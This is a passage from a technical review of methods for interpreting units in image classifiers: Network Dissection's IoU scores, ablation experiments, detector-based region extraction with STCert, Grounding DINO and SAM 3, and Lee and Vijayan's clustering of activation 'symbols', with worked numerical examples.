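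The researchers run every photograph through the network and collect each unit's activations at all positions of its feature map. They set the unit's threshold at the value that only 0.5 percent of these activations exceed. This makes units with generally large activations comparable to units with generally small ones.

A feature map is much coarser than the photograph. In the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, a map has 14 × 14 positions for an image of 224 × 224 pixels, or one position for every 16 × 16 pixels. Network Dissection enlarges the map to the size of the labels by interpolation, which fills in intermediate values between neighbouring positions. All pixels at or above the threshold form the unit's active region.

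The last step compares this region with the mask of every concept. The score is the intersection over union (IoU), the area that two regions share divided by the area they cover together:

IoU = Σ |M ∩ L| / Σ |M ∪ L|

Here M is the unit's active region in one photograph, L is the concept's mask in the same photograph, and the bars count pixels. The sums run over the whole dataset, except for photographs that have no labels of the concept's type, so a photograph labelled only for texture can't lower a unit's IoU for an object. Bau and colleagues call a unit a detector for a concept if the IoU exceeds 0.04. If several concepts pass, they label the unit with the one that has the highest IoU.

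Suppose a photograph is divided into 100 squares, and a tiger covers 12 of them and a tree covers 20. A unit is active on 10 squares: 8 on the tiger, 1 on the tree and 1 on the grass.

| Concept | Squares in the mask | Active squares inside it | Squares in the union | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 12 | 8 | 12 + 10 − 8 = 14 | 0.57 |
| Tree | 20 | 1 | 20 + 10 − 1 = 29 | 0.03 |

The unit counts as a tiger detector but falls just below the cut-off for trees. If a second photograph shows another tiger on 12 squares and the unit stays inactive, the union for "tiger" grows to 26 and the score falls to 8/26, or 0.31. The formula adds up the pixels of all photographs before dividing, so missed tigers and any activity on photographs without tigers both lower the score.

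The tree doesn't have to be cut out of the photograph, because its squares lie outside the tiger's mask. Activity there enlarges the union and lowers the score for "tiger". The class selectivity index instead counts activity anywhere in the photograph toward the photograph's one label.

Masks can't separate concepts that share the same pixels, as a tiger and its legs do. They also don't show what caused a unit's activity inside them. A unit that is active only on grass near animals would probably get the label "grass", with a somewhat lower score because grass without animals adds to the union but not to the intersection.

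### What a low score means

If the active region and the mask have the same area, they need to share only about 8 percent of that area to reach an IoU of 0.04. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) calls this cut-off surprisingly low and criticises the lack of any explanation for it. Even in ResNet, the most interpretable network in the original comparison, only a small fraction of units pass. Bau and colleagues report that a different cut-off changes the number of detectors in every network but leaves the ranking of the networks stable. This stability supports their comparisons between networks, but not the label of any particular unit.

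Some low scores come from the method itself, because the threshold makes every unit active at about 0.5 percent of positions, whatever it detects. If a unit is active on 0.5 percent of the pixels in the photographs used for the score, and sky covers 10 percent of those pixels, the unit's IoU for sky can't exceed 0.05, even if it is active only on sky. If walls cover 20 percent, the limit for a unit active only on walls is 0.025, which is too low for it to count as a detector. A low IoU can therefore mean that most of the activity lies outside the object, or that the activity lies entirely on the object but covers little of it.

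Bau and colleagues also asked people whether the labels fitted. Raters saw 15 images for each unit of an AlexNet trained on scenes, with the most active patches highlighted. In the last convolutional layer, raters accepted 71 percent of the method's labels, compared with 91 percent of labels people had written. In the first layer, the figures were 37 and 82 percent. These results may be too favourable because they cover only units that people had described consistently (194 of 256 in the last convolutional layer).

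The mismatches arise partly because the method can only assign labels that Broden contains. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) acknowledge in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, a longer account of the method, that a unit matching some other recognisable concept will score badly. They also show a unit that people described as "horizontal lines" but the method labelled "crosswalk".

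A further experiment tested whether single units match concepts better than random mixtures of units do. Bau and colleagues replaced the 256 units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer with 256 random mixtures of them, chosen to preserve all the information in the layer. The number of distinct concepts with a matching detector fell by 80 percent, so random mixtures are evidently much harder to match to concepts than single units are. Some concepts may still correspond to a particular combination of units, as Bau and colleagues expected, but Network Dissection doesn't search for those.

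### Removing units from a scene classifier

*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* raises the more basic objection that overlap doesn't show that the network uses a unit for the concept in its label. A unit might be active on snow even if the later layers don't use its output. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, had already looked into this by removing units from a VGG-16 that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene.

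The researchers first labelled the units by comparing each unit's active region, the top 1 percent of its activations, with masks for 1,825 concepts. A segmentation model, which assigns concepts to pixels, drew the masks. The model's mean IoU on objects was only 23.4 percent, so some of the disagreement between units and masks comes from errors in the masks. The 512 units of the last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object, as well as some parts, materials and colours. Unit 150 matched airplanes with an IoU of 9.0 percent, although "airplane" was not one of the scene labels.

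Then they set units to zero and measured how well the network could still tell one scene class from all the others, in a balanced test where guessing gives 50 percent accuracy. The four units most important for recognizing "ski resort" detected snow, mountains, houses and trees.

| Units removed | Accuracy for "ski resort" (chance 50%) | Accuracy over all 365 classes (chance 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
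| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 20 most important for "ski resort" | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Removing only the top four reduced the accuracy for ski resorts to 64.0 percent. The pattern held for the other classes. When the researchers removed each class's own 20 most important units, the accuracy for that class fell to 53.0 percent on average. They ranked the units on training photographs and measured the drop in accuracy on different ones, so they didn't pick units that just happened to matter for the test set.

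The network lost almost all of its ability to recognise ski resorts, while its overall accuracy fell by less than one point. Morcos and colleagues looked at overall accuracy, which may help explain why they found no special damage from removing selective units.

The link between overlap and cause is weaker than these figures suggest. Bau and colleagues chose the 20 units by the damage their removal caused and looked at their labels afterwards. The experiment shows that the network needs the snow unit to recognise ski resorts, but not that it needs the unit's activity on snow, because setting a unit to zero erases its entire feature map, including any activity on trees or sky. To test whether the activity on snow matters, a researcher would have to erase only the activations on snow, then only those elsewhere, and compare the damage. Bau and colleagues do find that units important to many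 classes tend to have higher IoU scores, which is some evidence that overlap and usefulness are related.

They tested this more directly in a network that generates pictures of churches. This time they chose the units by overlap, taking the 20 that best matched trees. Removing them reduced the area of trees by 53.3 percent across 10,000 pictures and left the buildings intact. The network filled in walls and windows where the trees had been. Overlap did predict the effect here, but in a classifier, a neighbouring object in the photograph can cause a unit's activity. That can't happen in a generator, which computes its units' activity before the picture exists.

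### Are these units object detectors?

Gale and colleagues think not. They tested the units that Zhou and colleagues had found matched "bus" best in three networks, using ImageNet photographs and only their whole-image labels. ImageNet has three bus classes (school bus, trolleybus and minibus).

| Network | Mean activation, buses | Mean activation, other photographs | Buses among the 60 most activating photographs |
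|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet | 72.5 | 22.8 | 0% |
| GoogLeNet trained on scenes | 41.0 | 11.8 | 27% |
| VGG-16 trained on scenes | 157.6 | 15.2 | 53% |

All three units are more active for buses on average, but in the last column none reaches the 75 percent that an earlier definition of object detectors required.

Gale and colleagues also borrowed measures from signal detection. The hit rate is the share of a class's photographs that activate the unit above a threshold. Their false-alarm rate is the share of the photographs above the threshold that belong to other classes. They chose the threshold that maximised informedness, which is the hit rate plus the share of other classes' photographs that stay below the threshold, minus 1. At that threshold, every unit they analysed in AlexNet had a false-alarm rate of at least 96 percent. Raising the threshold lowers the false-alarm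 rate but also the hit rate. For the Monarch butterfly unit described earlier, a threshold that only the top 60 photographs exceed cuts the false-alarm rate to 2 percent, but the hit rate is then only 5 percent. If the threshold has to exclude every photograph from other classes, the best unit in the network has a hit rate of 8 percent.

Some of the false alarms could be correct detections. A photograph labelled "traffic light" may also show a bus, and a unit that responds to the bus is then marked wrong. Gale and colleagues scored each photograph by its label and don't describe checking the images for unlabelled buses or butterflies.

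Their averages allow a rough test, however. Suppose the first GoogLeNet unit responds only to buses, and as strongly to unlabelled buses as to labelled ones. Its mean is 72.5 on labelled buses and 22.8 on the other photographs, so 31 percent of those other photographs would have to contain a bus. The same calculation gives 29 percent for the second unit and 10 percent for the third. In ReImageNet, just under a third of the validation photographs have boxes with different labels across all 1,000 classes, so even 10 percent is far too many for buses alone. Unlabelled buses can't explain the zero in the table either, because some labelled buses should then have ranked among the top 60 as well. More likely, the unit responds most strongly to something that Broden doesn't label.

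The result is similar for the Monarch unit. Its informedness is 0.82, so at least 82 percent of the 1,241 Monarch photographs, about 1,020, must lie above the threshold. If these are less than 1 percent of all the photographs above it, more than 100,000 others are above it too, which is too many to be unnoticed Monarchs in a set of 721,536. Unlabelled objects also can't explain why the unit missed some Monarchs. Wrong labels could explain a few of those misses, but probably not many, because Gale and colleagues kept only the photographs that AlexNet had classified correctly.

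The rarity of the class explains much more, as it did for the water unit. With an informedness of 0.82, the unit can exceed its threshold on up to 18 percent of the other photographs. There are about 580 of those for every photograph of a Monarch, so there can be up to about 104 false alarms per Monarch photograph.

Bau and colleagues also tested unit 150, which they call an airplane detector, on ImageNet's whole-image labels, and they considered the result a success. A simple threshold on the unit separated the two airplane classes from the rest with a balanced accuracy of 85.6 percent, which is the average of the hit rate and the share of other photographs that stay below the threshold. This is equivalent to an informedness of 0.71, lower than the 0.82 of the Monarch unit, which Gale and colleagues refuse to call a butterfly detector. If the error rate were the same for airplane photographs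 and all others, about 99 of every 100 ImageNet photographs above the threshold would have no airplane label.

The two groups therefore disagree more about what a unit must do to count as a detector than about how units behave. Gale and colleagues are right that nobody could use either unit alone to find airplanes or butterflies in a large collection of photographs. But their whole-image labels can't show where in a photograph a unit is active.

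Units in fully connected layers have no positions, so their activations can't be compared with a mask. Dalal, Sarker and colleagues (2023) instead used lists of the objects in each photograph to study 64 such units in a scene classifier (*Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning*). For each unit, a program looked for a concept present in the photographs that activated it strongly and absent from those that didn't. The researchers then tested the concept on new photographs from Google Images. One unit, labelled "cross_walk", was strongly active for 88.7 percent of the photographs found with that search term and 28.9 percent of those found with other terms. For a unit labelled "building", the figures were 89.0 and 72.3 percent.

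Unlabelled objects probably explain many of the false alarms here, since the other search terms included "skyscraper" and "edifice". Dalal and colleagues accept a label if at least 80 percent of its own photographs strongly activate the unit, regardless of how many other photographs also do, so both labels pass. Even for the crosswalk unit, we can't tell from the lists whether it responds to the painted stripes, the road or the traffic.

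### Masks from a text-prompted model

Network Dissection needs masks, but people have outlined all the objects in only a few collections of photographs. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) uses an open-vocabulary segmentation model, CAT-Seg, instead of hand-drawn masks. The user provides a list of concepts, and CAT-Seg assigns each pixel to one of them. Such models make mistakes, but they work on any photographs and can segment concepts that no annotator has labelled.

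The explanations can also combine up to three concepts with AND, OR and AND NOT, and a search looks for the combination with the highest IoU. For a unit that responds to both tigers and water, "tiger OR water" could score higher than either concept alone. The operators work pixel by pixel, so "cat AND white" picks out the white parts of cats. The operators can't express "grass near a cow", because the grass and the cow occupy different pixels.

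La Rosa and Gilpin tested whether machine-made masks give worse explanations than human-made ones. They probed the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet18 trained on scenes, using photographs from ADE20K, a collection that people have outlined in detail. They divided each unit's activations into five ranges instead of using a single threshold, and searched for an explanation of each range.

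| Activation range | Average IoU, human masks | Average IoU, CAT-Seg masks |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.219 | 0.212 |
| Highest | 0.070 | 0.079 |

Neither difference is large. In the highest range, the scores of individual units have a standard deviation of 0.044, and four other segmentation models gave averages between 0.064 and 0.082. By this measure, the machine-made masks are about as good as the human ones.

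The lowest range has the higher scores, but they mean very little because large regions overlap a good deal by chance. For example, two unrelated regions that each cover 36 percent of the pixels have an expected IoU of about 0.22. La Rosa and Gilpin note that when weak activations match nothing in particular, the search tends to return the same default explanations, such as "building" with human masks and "person" with CAT-Seg.

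For the strongest activations, the study also reports separately the two measures of overlap that the IoU merges into one number. With human masks, on average 18 percent of the active area lay inside the regions of the explanation's concepts, and 14 percent of the area of those regions was active. On average, more than four fifths of the strongest activity therefore lay outside the best description the search could find, even with three concepts to combine.

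The two sets of masks can also produce similar scores but different labels. In the highest range, the human and CAT-Seg masks led to the same concepts only 56 percent of the time. Some differences are harmless, such as "cd player" against "video player", while others are errors, as when CAT-Seg labels vertical tanks as arcade machines. Sometimes the right concept is missing from the list. One unit seemed to respond to shops and shop windows, which ADE20K doesn't label, so both methods produced related concepts such as "trade name". When the researchers added the missing concepts and used CAT-Seg to generate new masks, the new explanation included those concepts and had a higher IoU.

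A high IoU doesn't guarantee a good explanation either. La Rosa and Gilpin also studied a ResNet50 trained to tell bird species apart. They had no human masks for the bird photographs, so they first probed the network with ADE20K. One explanation in the highest activation range was "pool table", with an IoU of 0.328, more than three times the airplane unit's score, but the bird photographs contain no pool tables.

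## Second Thought Certification: finding the object's region from a class label

La Rosa and Gilpin had a model outline everything in a photograph. A researcher looking for the code of one class needs only the region of the labelled object, but needs it for many photographs of each class. Lee and Vijayan took these regions from Second Thought Certification (STCert), a method they had built to test a classifier's answer by showing it the object alone. *Having Second Thoughts?* (Lee and Vijayan, 2024; first posted in 2023) describes the method. They modelled it on selective attention in people, as when someone who hears a siren looks for a police car or an ambulance and disregards the rest of the street.

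### From a prediction to a region

The classifier first assigns the photograph a label, for example "tiger". The detector from *Grounding DINO* (2023) uses this label as a text prompt and draws boxes around whatever matches it in the photograph. SAM, Meta's Segment Anything Model, then outlines the object in each box. Finally, the classifier labels each region in isolation, and STCert certifies the prediction if at least one region is again labeled "tiger". If the detector finds nothing for the class name, STCert uses a broader category, such as "dog" instead of "German shepherd".

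In the simpler version, which Lee and Vijayan call naive, the classifier gets the photograph with everything outside the mask blanked out:

x′ = x · m + (1 − m) · B

Here x is the photograph, B is a blank image, and m is the mask, which is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere. The multiplication works pixel by pixel, so the formula keeps the photograph's pixels where m is 1 and replaces the rest with blank ones. The photograph of the tiger by the river becomes a tiger on a blank background.

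Because the large blank area may disrupt the classifiers, Lee and Vijayan also made a context-aware version, which crops a box around the object and resizes it to the classifiers' input size of 224 × 224 pixels. They tried five box sizes, each including more of the surroundings than the last.

### How often the two answers agree

Lee and Vijayan tested six classifiers on validation photographs from several subsets of ImageNet. On Mixed_10, a subset with classes from ten broad categories, ResNet18 with masks gave the same answer twice for 73.6 percent of the photographs and ResNet50 for 80.3 percent. The other four ranged from 71.0 to 77.6 percent.

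The paper reports an accuracy of 0.65 to 0.74 for certified predictions, depending on the classifier. This is evidently the share of all photographs that were both certified and correct, rather than the share of certified answers that were correct. The chart it comes from also counts certified errors, correct answers that failed the check, and photographs in which the detector found no box. If the 0.74 belongs to ResNet50, then about 92 percent of its certified answers (0.74 out of 0.803) were correct.

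The check removed many errors, but it also rejected some correct answers, which lowered the share of correct answers by roughly 10 percent or more. It was better at removing confusions between categories, such as a dog and a lion, than confusions within a category, such as two breeds of dog.

Lee and Vijayan looked at the errors between categories that ResNet18 still made after certification. In six of the photographs, the true object and the certified one were both present. One photograph was labeled "canoe", but the certified answer was "paddle". The classifier named the paddle, the detector found it, and the classifier confirmed it. Each step worked correctly, but a researcher who filed the resulting region under the photograph's label would be studying a paddle as if it were a canoe.

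STCert can't prevent this, because it tests only whether the named object is in the picture. When Lee and Vijayan later used it to extract class codes, they kept only the training photographs for which the classifier's first prediction matched the label. That removes the paddle, but it also drops every canoe photograph that the classifier misclassified.

### Adding the surroundings back

Replacing masks with boxes raised the share of certified correct answers for all six classifiers, and wider boxes raised it further. Certified errors also increased, but by less. The vision transformer gained the most from added context and ResNet50 the least.

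Some of this gain comes automatically from enlarging the box. A larger box makes the second input more like the first, and if the box covered the entire photograph, the classifier would give the same answer both times. A match on a very wide box is therefore weak evidence that the box has isolated the object.

Lee and Vijayan also listed, for each of the six classifiers, the ten classes that gained most from replacing masks with boxes, averaged over the five box sizes. "Canoe" was in the top three on every list. They suggest that a canoe's internal features are so simple that the classifiers need its surroundings to tell it from other things. This is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of context, because going from masks to boxes also removes the blank area and enlarges the object. "Butcher shop" and "confectionery store" are on all six lists too, and it's hard to say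 what a shop's surroundings are when the photograph was taken inside it.

### Accuracy on the regions alone

In their later paper, Lee and Vijayan tested whether classifiers can recognise objects from these regions. They used photographs from Mixed_13, a similar subset with 78 classes, and also cropped each region around its centre. The table gives accuracy relative to accuracy on the full photographs, so 0.851 means 851 correct answers on regions for every 1,000 correct answers on full photographs.

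| Classifier | Whole region | 81% of its pixels | 64% | 49% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.851 | 0.835 | 0.819 | 0.790 |
| ResNet50 | 0.896 | 0.880 | 0.870 | 0.852 |
| VGG19 | 0.839 | 0.817 | 0.799 | 0.773 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.870 | 0.848 | 0.829 | 0.813 |
| Vision transformer | 0.896 | 0.879 | 0.868 | 0.851 |

Lee and Vijayan conclude that the classifiers can use the internal features of objects. The smallest crops support this better than the whole regions do, because a whole box also includes background. Even an ellipse that touches all four sides of its box leaves 21 percent of the box as background, and a tiger with its legs apart and its tail raised leaves more. The smallest crops keep 49 percent of the pixels, so their sides are 70 percent as long as the original ones. A centred crop of this size lies entirely inside the ellipse, so for an object of roughly that shape, it contains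 only the object. ResNet18 keeps 79 percent of its accuracy on these crops.

The same numbers show a weakness of STCert. A classifier that can usually name an object from the middle half of its box will often certify a box that cuts off the tiger's head and legs. It will also certify many boxes that are too large, since wider boxes pass more often. Agreement between the two answers shows that the region contains enough of the tiger to recognise, but it is very little evidence of where the edges of the box should be.

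### Which photographs remain

In Volkov and colleagues' test, EVA-02 kept only about 63 percent of its accuracy on tight crops, far less than the older classifiers kept here. This is probably mostly because their crops included small and partly hidden objects. STCert returns a region only if the detector can find the object from its name and the classifier then recognises it with little or no help from the surroundings.

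The certified regions are a biased sample. They exclude many canoes, as well as any tiger half hidden in undergrowth that the classifier recognises in the full photograph but not in a crop. The codes that Lee and Vijayan extract from these regions (discussed in the next section) therefore describe objects that are easy to recognise alone. The codes may not apply to the rest of the class, and testing them only on certified regions will make them look more reliable than they are.

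The bias is worse because the classifier under study also gives the second answer. STCert doesn't require this, and Lee and Vijayan tried using a different network for the second answer on adversarial images. These are photographs with changes too small for people to notice that make a classifier give a wrong answer. When ResNet18 gave both answers, STCert flagged 37 percent of these images, either by rejecting the answer or by finding no region. When ResNet50 gave the second answer, STCert flagged 80 percent.

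The changes were designed to fool the first classifier, so this comparison exaggerates how independent two networks are on ordinary photographs. But Lee and Vijayan report that a different second classifier also detected wrong answers more reliably on normal images. A researcher studying ResNet18 could use another network for the check, so that the choice of which photographs stay in the study no longer depends on ResNet18's ability to recognise isolated objects.

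### Which box does STCert return?

Lee and Vijayan used the context-aware version to extract codes, and an appendix to the later paper lists its steps. STCert detects a box and makes five candidates, the box itself followed by four enlargements. The classifier then labels each candidate. If any label matches the original prediction, STCert returns "the bounding box as ROI"; otherwise it returns nothing.

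The appendix doesn't make clear whether STCert returns the original box or the enlarged one that produced the match. Suppose a canoe's own box yields "paddle", and only the widest candidate, which includes the paddlers and the water, yields "canoe". The original box would then have failed the test, and the widest would contain the confounding objects that the region was meant to exclude.

The accuracy table suggests that the method returns the original box. If every returned region were a crop on which the classifier had repeated its answer, accuracy on the regions would equal accuracy on the same full photographs, and the figure for ResNet18 would be 1 instead of 0.851. However, the figure could also be below 1 because photographs without a certified region counted as errors. According to the appendix, the naive version uses boxes, whereas the earlier paper describes masks. Anyone repeating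 the method would benefit from returning the smallest crop that passes and recording how much background it includes.

Photographs with several regions raise a similar problem. One match is enough to certify the prediction, but it doesn't certify the other boxes. If the detector draws one box around the tiger and another around a striped log, a researcher who doesn't check each box separately can accept both because the tiger's box matches.

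### Prompting for an object that isn't there

All of this depends on the detector, which has trouble when the named object is absent. *Segment Anything Model for automated image data annotation* (2024) gave Grounding DINO phrases that matched nothing in the picture, such as "pink stain". The detector still returned many boxes, mostly large ones covering most of the objects in the scene. *Bringing the Context Back into Object Recognition, Robustly* (2024) likewise found that Grounding DINO works well when the object is known to be present but otherwise tends to produce false boxes. For example, it may box a person when prompted for sunglasses. For photographs that might not contain the named object, the researchers switched to another detector, OWLv2, and accepted that it would miss more real objects.

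STCert is especially vulnerable to large false boxes. If the classifier wrongly classifies a photograph as "tiger" and the detector draws a box around most of the scene, the second input is almost the same as the first, so the classifier is likely to repeat its mistake. Keeping only correctly classified photographs avoids most such cases if the labels are right.

A researcher starting today could replace both models with SAM 3, a model from Meta that takes a short noun phrase and returns a mask for every matching object (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025). SAM 3 separately estimates whether the named object is in the picture. It multiplies this presence score by each candidate mask's score and keeps the masks whose product is at least 0.5, so a low presence score rules out every mask.

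Carion and colleagues trained SAM 3 partly on hard negatives, which are phrases for things that are absent from an image but easy to confuse with something in it. They scored the model by the correlation between its yes-or-no answers and the truth, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Adding up to 30 hard negatives per image raised this score from 0.44 to 0.68 in a shortened training run. The finished model reached 0.82 on their main benchmark, compared with 0.94 for people. On five other groups of images, it scored between 0.66 and 0.86, while a version of Grounding DINO scored between 0 and 0.19. They built these tests with the same process that produced SAM 3's training data, which probably favours SAM 3, but the gap is very large.

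### Naming the wrong thing

Models can more easily reject a prompt for an absent object when nothing in the picture resembles that object. In *From Pixels to Concepts* (May 2026), Liang, Wang and colleagues tested the harder case, in which an object is visible but the prompt gives it a plausible but wrong name. They edited photographs in three ways and kept 2,146 after people checked them. For each photograph, they prompted the models with a correct name and a misleading one. The table shows how often two systems returned a mask for the misleading name.

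| Edit | Correct name | Misleading name | SAM 3 | Grounding DINO with SAM 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New surface pattern | suitcase | giraffe | 10.3% | 90.5% |
| New background | teddy bear | polar bear | 7.9% | 98.1% |
| New material | amethyst crystal | living dove | 66.3% | 99.3% |
| All edits | | | 21.2% | 94.5% |

The names are examples, one for each kind of edit. In nearly all of its errors, SAM 3 masked the edited object, so it found the right region despite the wrong name. Grounding DINO with SAM 2.1, a close relative of the pair in STCert, accepted almost every name, correct or not. Its masks for correct names were only slightly worse than SAM 3's, so a good mask from such a pair is no evidence that the name is right.

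The teddy bear in the snow shows how STCert can confirm a mistake. A classifier that relies on snow may call the teddy bear a polar bear. Grounding DINO will probably draw a box for "polar bear", and if the crop includes some snow, the classifier may give the same answer. The error rates alone don't prove that the snow causes the detector's errors, since the detector might draw a "polar bear" box around a teddy bear in any setting.

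Liang and colleagues also let a language model, GPT-5.5, inspect SAM 3's masks and try other prompts before accepting or rejecting a name. This cut the overall error rate from 21.2 to 13.5 percent and the rate for changed materials from 66.3 to 29.2 percent, but the rate for changed backgrounds rose from 7.9 to 12.0 percent.

### When SAM 3 rejects what is there

The presence score can also make SAM 3 reject an object that is in the image. Wu, Liu and Zhen (2026), in *SAM 3 Sees More Than It Detects*, found that SAM 3 accepted the prompt "glass" on 93 percent of a set of photographs of transparent objects, but "see-through object" on only 1 percent. An internal map, computed before the presence score takes effect, located the objects almost equally well for both prompts. SAM 3.1, which Meta released in March 2026 mainly to speed up video tracking, behaved almost identically.

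STCert prompts with class names, which SAM 3 usually accepts when the object is present. But on photographs of camouflaged animals, SAM 3 accepted the correct animal name only 67 percent of the time. The other third of these images would drop out before the classifier runs a second time, so replacing Grounding DINO with SAM 3 could bias the sample further towards animals that stand out from their surroundings.

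Class names can also be ambiguous. Mixed_13 includes the class "hip", meaning the fruit of a rose, but a detector given only that word could box part of a person. The second look helps here because a classifier is unlikely to label a person's hip as a rose hip. Stating the meaning in the prompt would also help, although the results for "glass" suggest trying several wordings.

SAM 3 may make errors if it is also used to find the confounding objects by prompting it with every other class name. *Promptable Concept Segmentation from Above* (2026) found that SAM 3 assigned wrong classes in aerial photographs when given a full list of class names, and suggests that it may struggle to tell tennis courts from basketball courts. *VIGIL* (2026), which checks generated product pictures for errors, relies on SAM 3 to find the objects first. The researchers prompted it with everything named in each picture's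 description, which is closer to searching for all the objects in a scene than to searching for one. When they compared its boxes with hand-drawn ones, every box was right in 52 images and at least one was wrong in 45.

Wu and colleagues' experiments suggest a partial remedy for datasets with labels. They set the presence score to 1, which makes SAM 3 treat the named object as present, and recovered most of the regions it had rejected for prompts such as "camouflaged object". A researcher who trusts an image's label, such as "tiger", could do the same. But some ImageNet labels are wrong, and for those photographs SAM 3 could return a region for an object that isn't there.

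## Extracting class codes from regions: Lee and Vijayan's symbols

STCert returns a box around an object, but boxes differ in size, and each can contain thousands of activations. To compare them, Lee and Vijayan reduce every box to nine activation vectors, then look for vectors that recur across photographs. They call the recurring patterns symbols rather than concepts because a pattern may not match anything a person would recognise.

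The method rests on four assumptions. A symbol is a pattern across all the channels of a layer. Each activation vector H is one symbol S plus noise ε (H = S + ε), so a researcher can replace the vector with its nearest symbol. A layer has far fewer symbols than possible vectors. Each symbol belongs to one place in the image, so an object's symbol has to come from the object's own region.

### From a box to nine vectors

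The photographs come from Mixed_13, the 78-class subset of ImageNet. Lee and Vijayan drew 200 training photographs per class at random, 15,600 in all, and kept those that the network under study classified correctly. The number of regions obtained from each of these ranged from none to several.

Lee and Vijayan next project each box onto four layers of the network, which in ResNet18 are the outputs of its four blocks. For a 224 × 224 pixel input, the first block has one grid position for every 4 × 4 pixels, and the last has one for every 32 × 32. If the box around a leopard is 192 pixels wide and 96 pixels high, it covers 48 × 24 positions in the first block and 6 × 3 in the last.

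ROI pooling, an operation from object detection, turns areas of any size into grids of one fixed size. It divides each area into three rows and three columns and keeps one number per channel for each cell. In the original operation, this number is the highest activation in the cell. A cell of the leopard's box covers 128 positions in the first block and 2 in the last. The numbers from all channels for one cell form an activation vector, which has 512 numbers in ResNet18's last block. Each box yields nine vectors per layer.

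Because the pooling takes the maximum separately for each channel, one vector can combine a channel's activation on the leopard's ear with another channel's activation on the grass behind it. The resulting vector may not match any single position in the image, especially in the first block, where each cell covers many positions. Small objects can have too few positions for the nine cells. A box of 64 × 64 pixels covers only about four positions in the last block, so the cells have to share them and some of their vectors will be copies.

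The corner cells also contain a lot of background. If the object is an ellipse that touches all four sides of its box, 45 percent of each corner cell lies outside the ellipse, compared with 3 percent of the cell in the middle of each side. Many of the maxima in four of the nine vectors can therefore come from the grass. Even the centre vector may reflect pixels outside the box, because of its receptive field.

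### From vectors to symbols

Many vectors contain only low values. If they are kept, the most prominent cluster forms around a vector of zeros, which carries no information about any class. Lee and Vijayan therefore drop the vectors whose values lie below the layer's mean activation. Their later formulas still include nine symbols for every region, so Lee and Vijayan presumably assign the dropped vectors to symbols afterwards, but they don't explain this.

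They then use UMAP to reduce each remaining vector to three numbers. UMAP arranges points in a space with fewer dimensions so that close neighbours stay close, but it doesn't reliably preserve the distances between points that were far apart. They set it to use 50 neighbours for each point.

The last step groups the points into clusters, and each cluster's centre is a symbol. The standard algorithm, K-means, starts with a chosen number of centres. It assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until the centres stop moving. Lee and Vijayan use an extension called X-means, which determines the number of clusters by balancing how closely they fit the points against the number of clusters used. They set a maximum of 1,000 clusters.

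A symbol is therefore a point in the three-dimensional space that UMAP constructed, and it doesn't directly show which of the 512 units are active. To find out, a researcher would have to average the original vectors in the cluster. The assumption that a vector is a symbol plus noise applies to the original vectors, but the method finds the nearest symbol after UMAP has stretched some distances and shrunk others.

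In the June 2024 version of the paper, X-means found 960 clusters in ResNet18's first block and 940 in the second, then reached the maximum of 1,000 in the third and fourth. It also reached the maximum in the last two layers of the other three networks. Lee and Vijayan suggest that the vectors become more homogeneous in deeper layers. This is hard to follow, since more clusters would normally indicate more varied vectors. They kept the maximum at 1,000 because many of the symbols could be merged. That may be reasonable, but we can't tell how many symbols a layer has when the count stops at its limit, so the assumption that the number is small remains untested.

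### From nine symbols to a class

Lee and Vijayan connect symbols with classes using a table that has a row for each symbol and a column for each class. Whenever symbol i appears in a region from a photograph labelled with class j, they add 1 to the count C(i, j). Some symbols were spread over many classes. Others appeared mostly with one class, and these were rare in early layers and more common in late ones.

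They convert each row to probabilities with the softmax function:

P(i, j) = e^C(i, j) / Σₙ e^C(i, n)

where the sum runs over all 78 classes. For a new region, they find its nine symbols, look up the nine rows, and average the probabilities for each class:

P(j) = (P(S₁, j) + … + P(S₉, j)) / 9

The class with the highest average is the prediction.

Suppose a symbol appeared 12 times with leopards, 7 times with jaguars, and never with anything else. Its frequencies are 12/19 and 7/19, or 0.63 and 0.37, but softmax gives 0.993 and 0.007. Softmax depends only on the difference between the counts, so 112 and 107 would give the same values, although the symbol would then be almost equally common in both classes. With up to 140,400 vectors spread over 1,000 symbols, differences of five or more must occur often.

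In effect, each frequently seen symbol counts as one vote for its most common class. Suppose five of a region's nine symbols have counts of 55 for leopard and 45 for jaguar, and the other four have counts of 5 and 45. Averaging the softmax values gives leopard about 0.56, so the prediction is leopard. Averaging the frequencies instead gives leopard 0.35 and jaguar 0.65, so the prediction is jaguar.

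Classes with more regions also gain an unfair advantage. If the network classified more leopards than jaguars correctly, there might be 200 leopard regions and 150 jaguar regions. A symbol that appears once for every ten regions of either class then has counts of 20 and 15, and softmax again gives 0.993 for leopard, even though the symbol is equally common in both classes. However, softmax avoids giving high values to rare symbols. A symbol that appeared once, with a leopard, gets 0.03 for leopard, whereas the frequency would be 1.

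The November 2024 version tests the predictions with K-means and a fixed number of symbols. With 1,000 symbols per block, ResNet18 gave these results:

| Block | Test regions whose label the symbols predict |
|---|---|
| First | 21.9% |
| Second | 27.0% |
| Third | 47.2% |
| Fourth | 80.5% |

Random guessing among 78 classes would be correct 1.3 percent of the time. Lee and Vijayan rightly warn against comparing these figures with the classifier's accuracy, because the classifier chooses among 1,000 classes.

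Softmax distorts the probabilities, but 80.5 percent is still a fair measure of how often this rule finds the label on test regions. The rule can usually identify a region's class even after compression from nine vectors of 512 numbers to nine entries from a list of 1,000.

### Does the network use the symbols?

Lee and Vijayan also built a table from the network's answers instead of the labels, and found that symbols predict those answers on test photographs too. They infer that the network may use symbols to classify photographs. But if both tables came from the same correctly classified training photographs, they would be identical, because the network's answers for those photographs match the labels.

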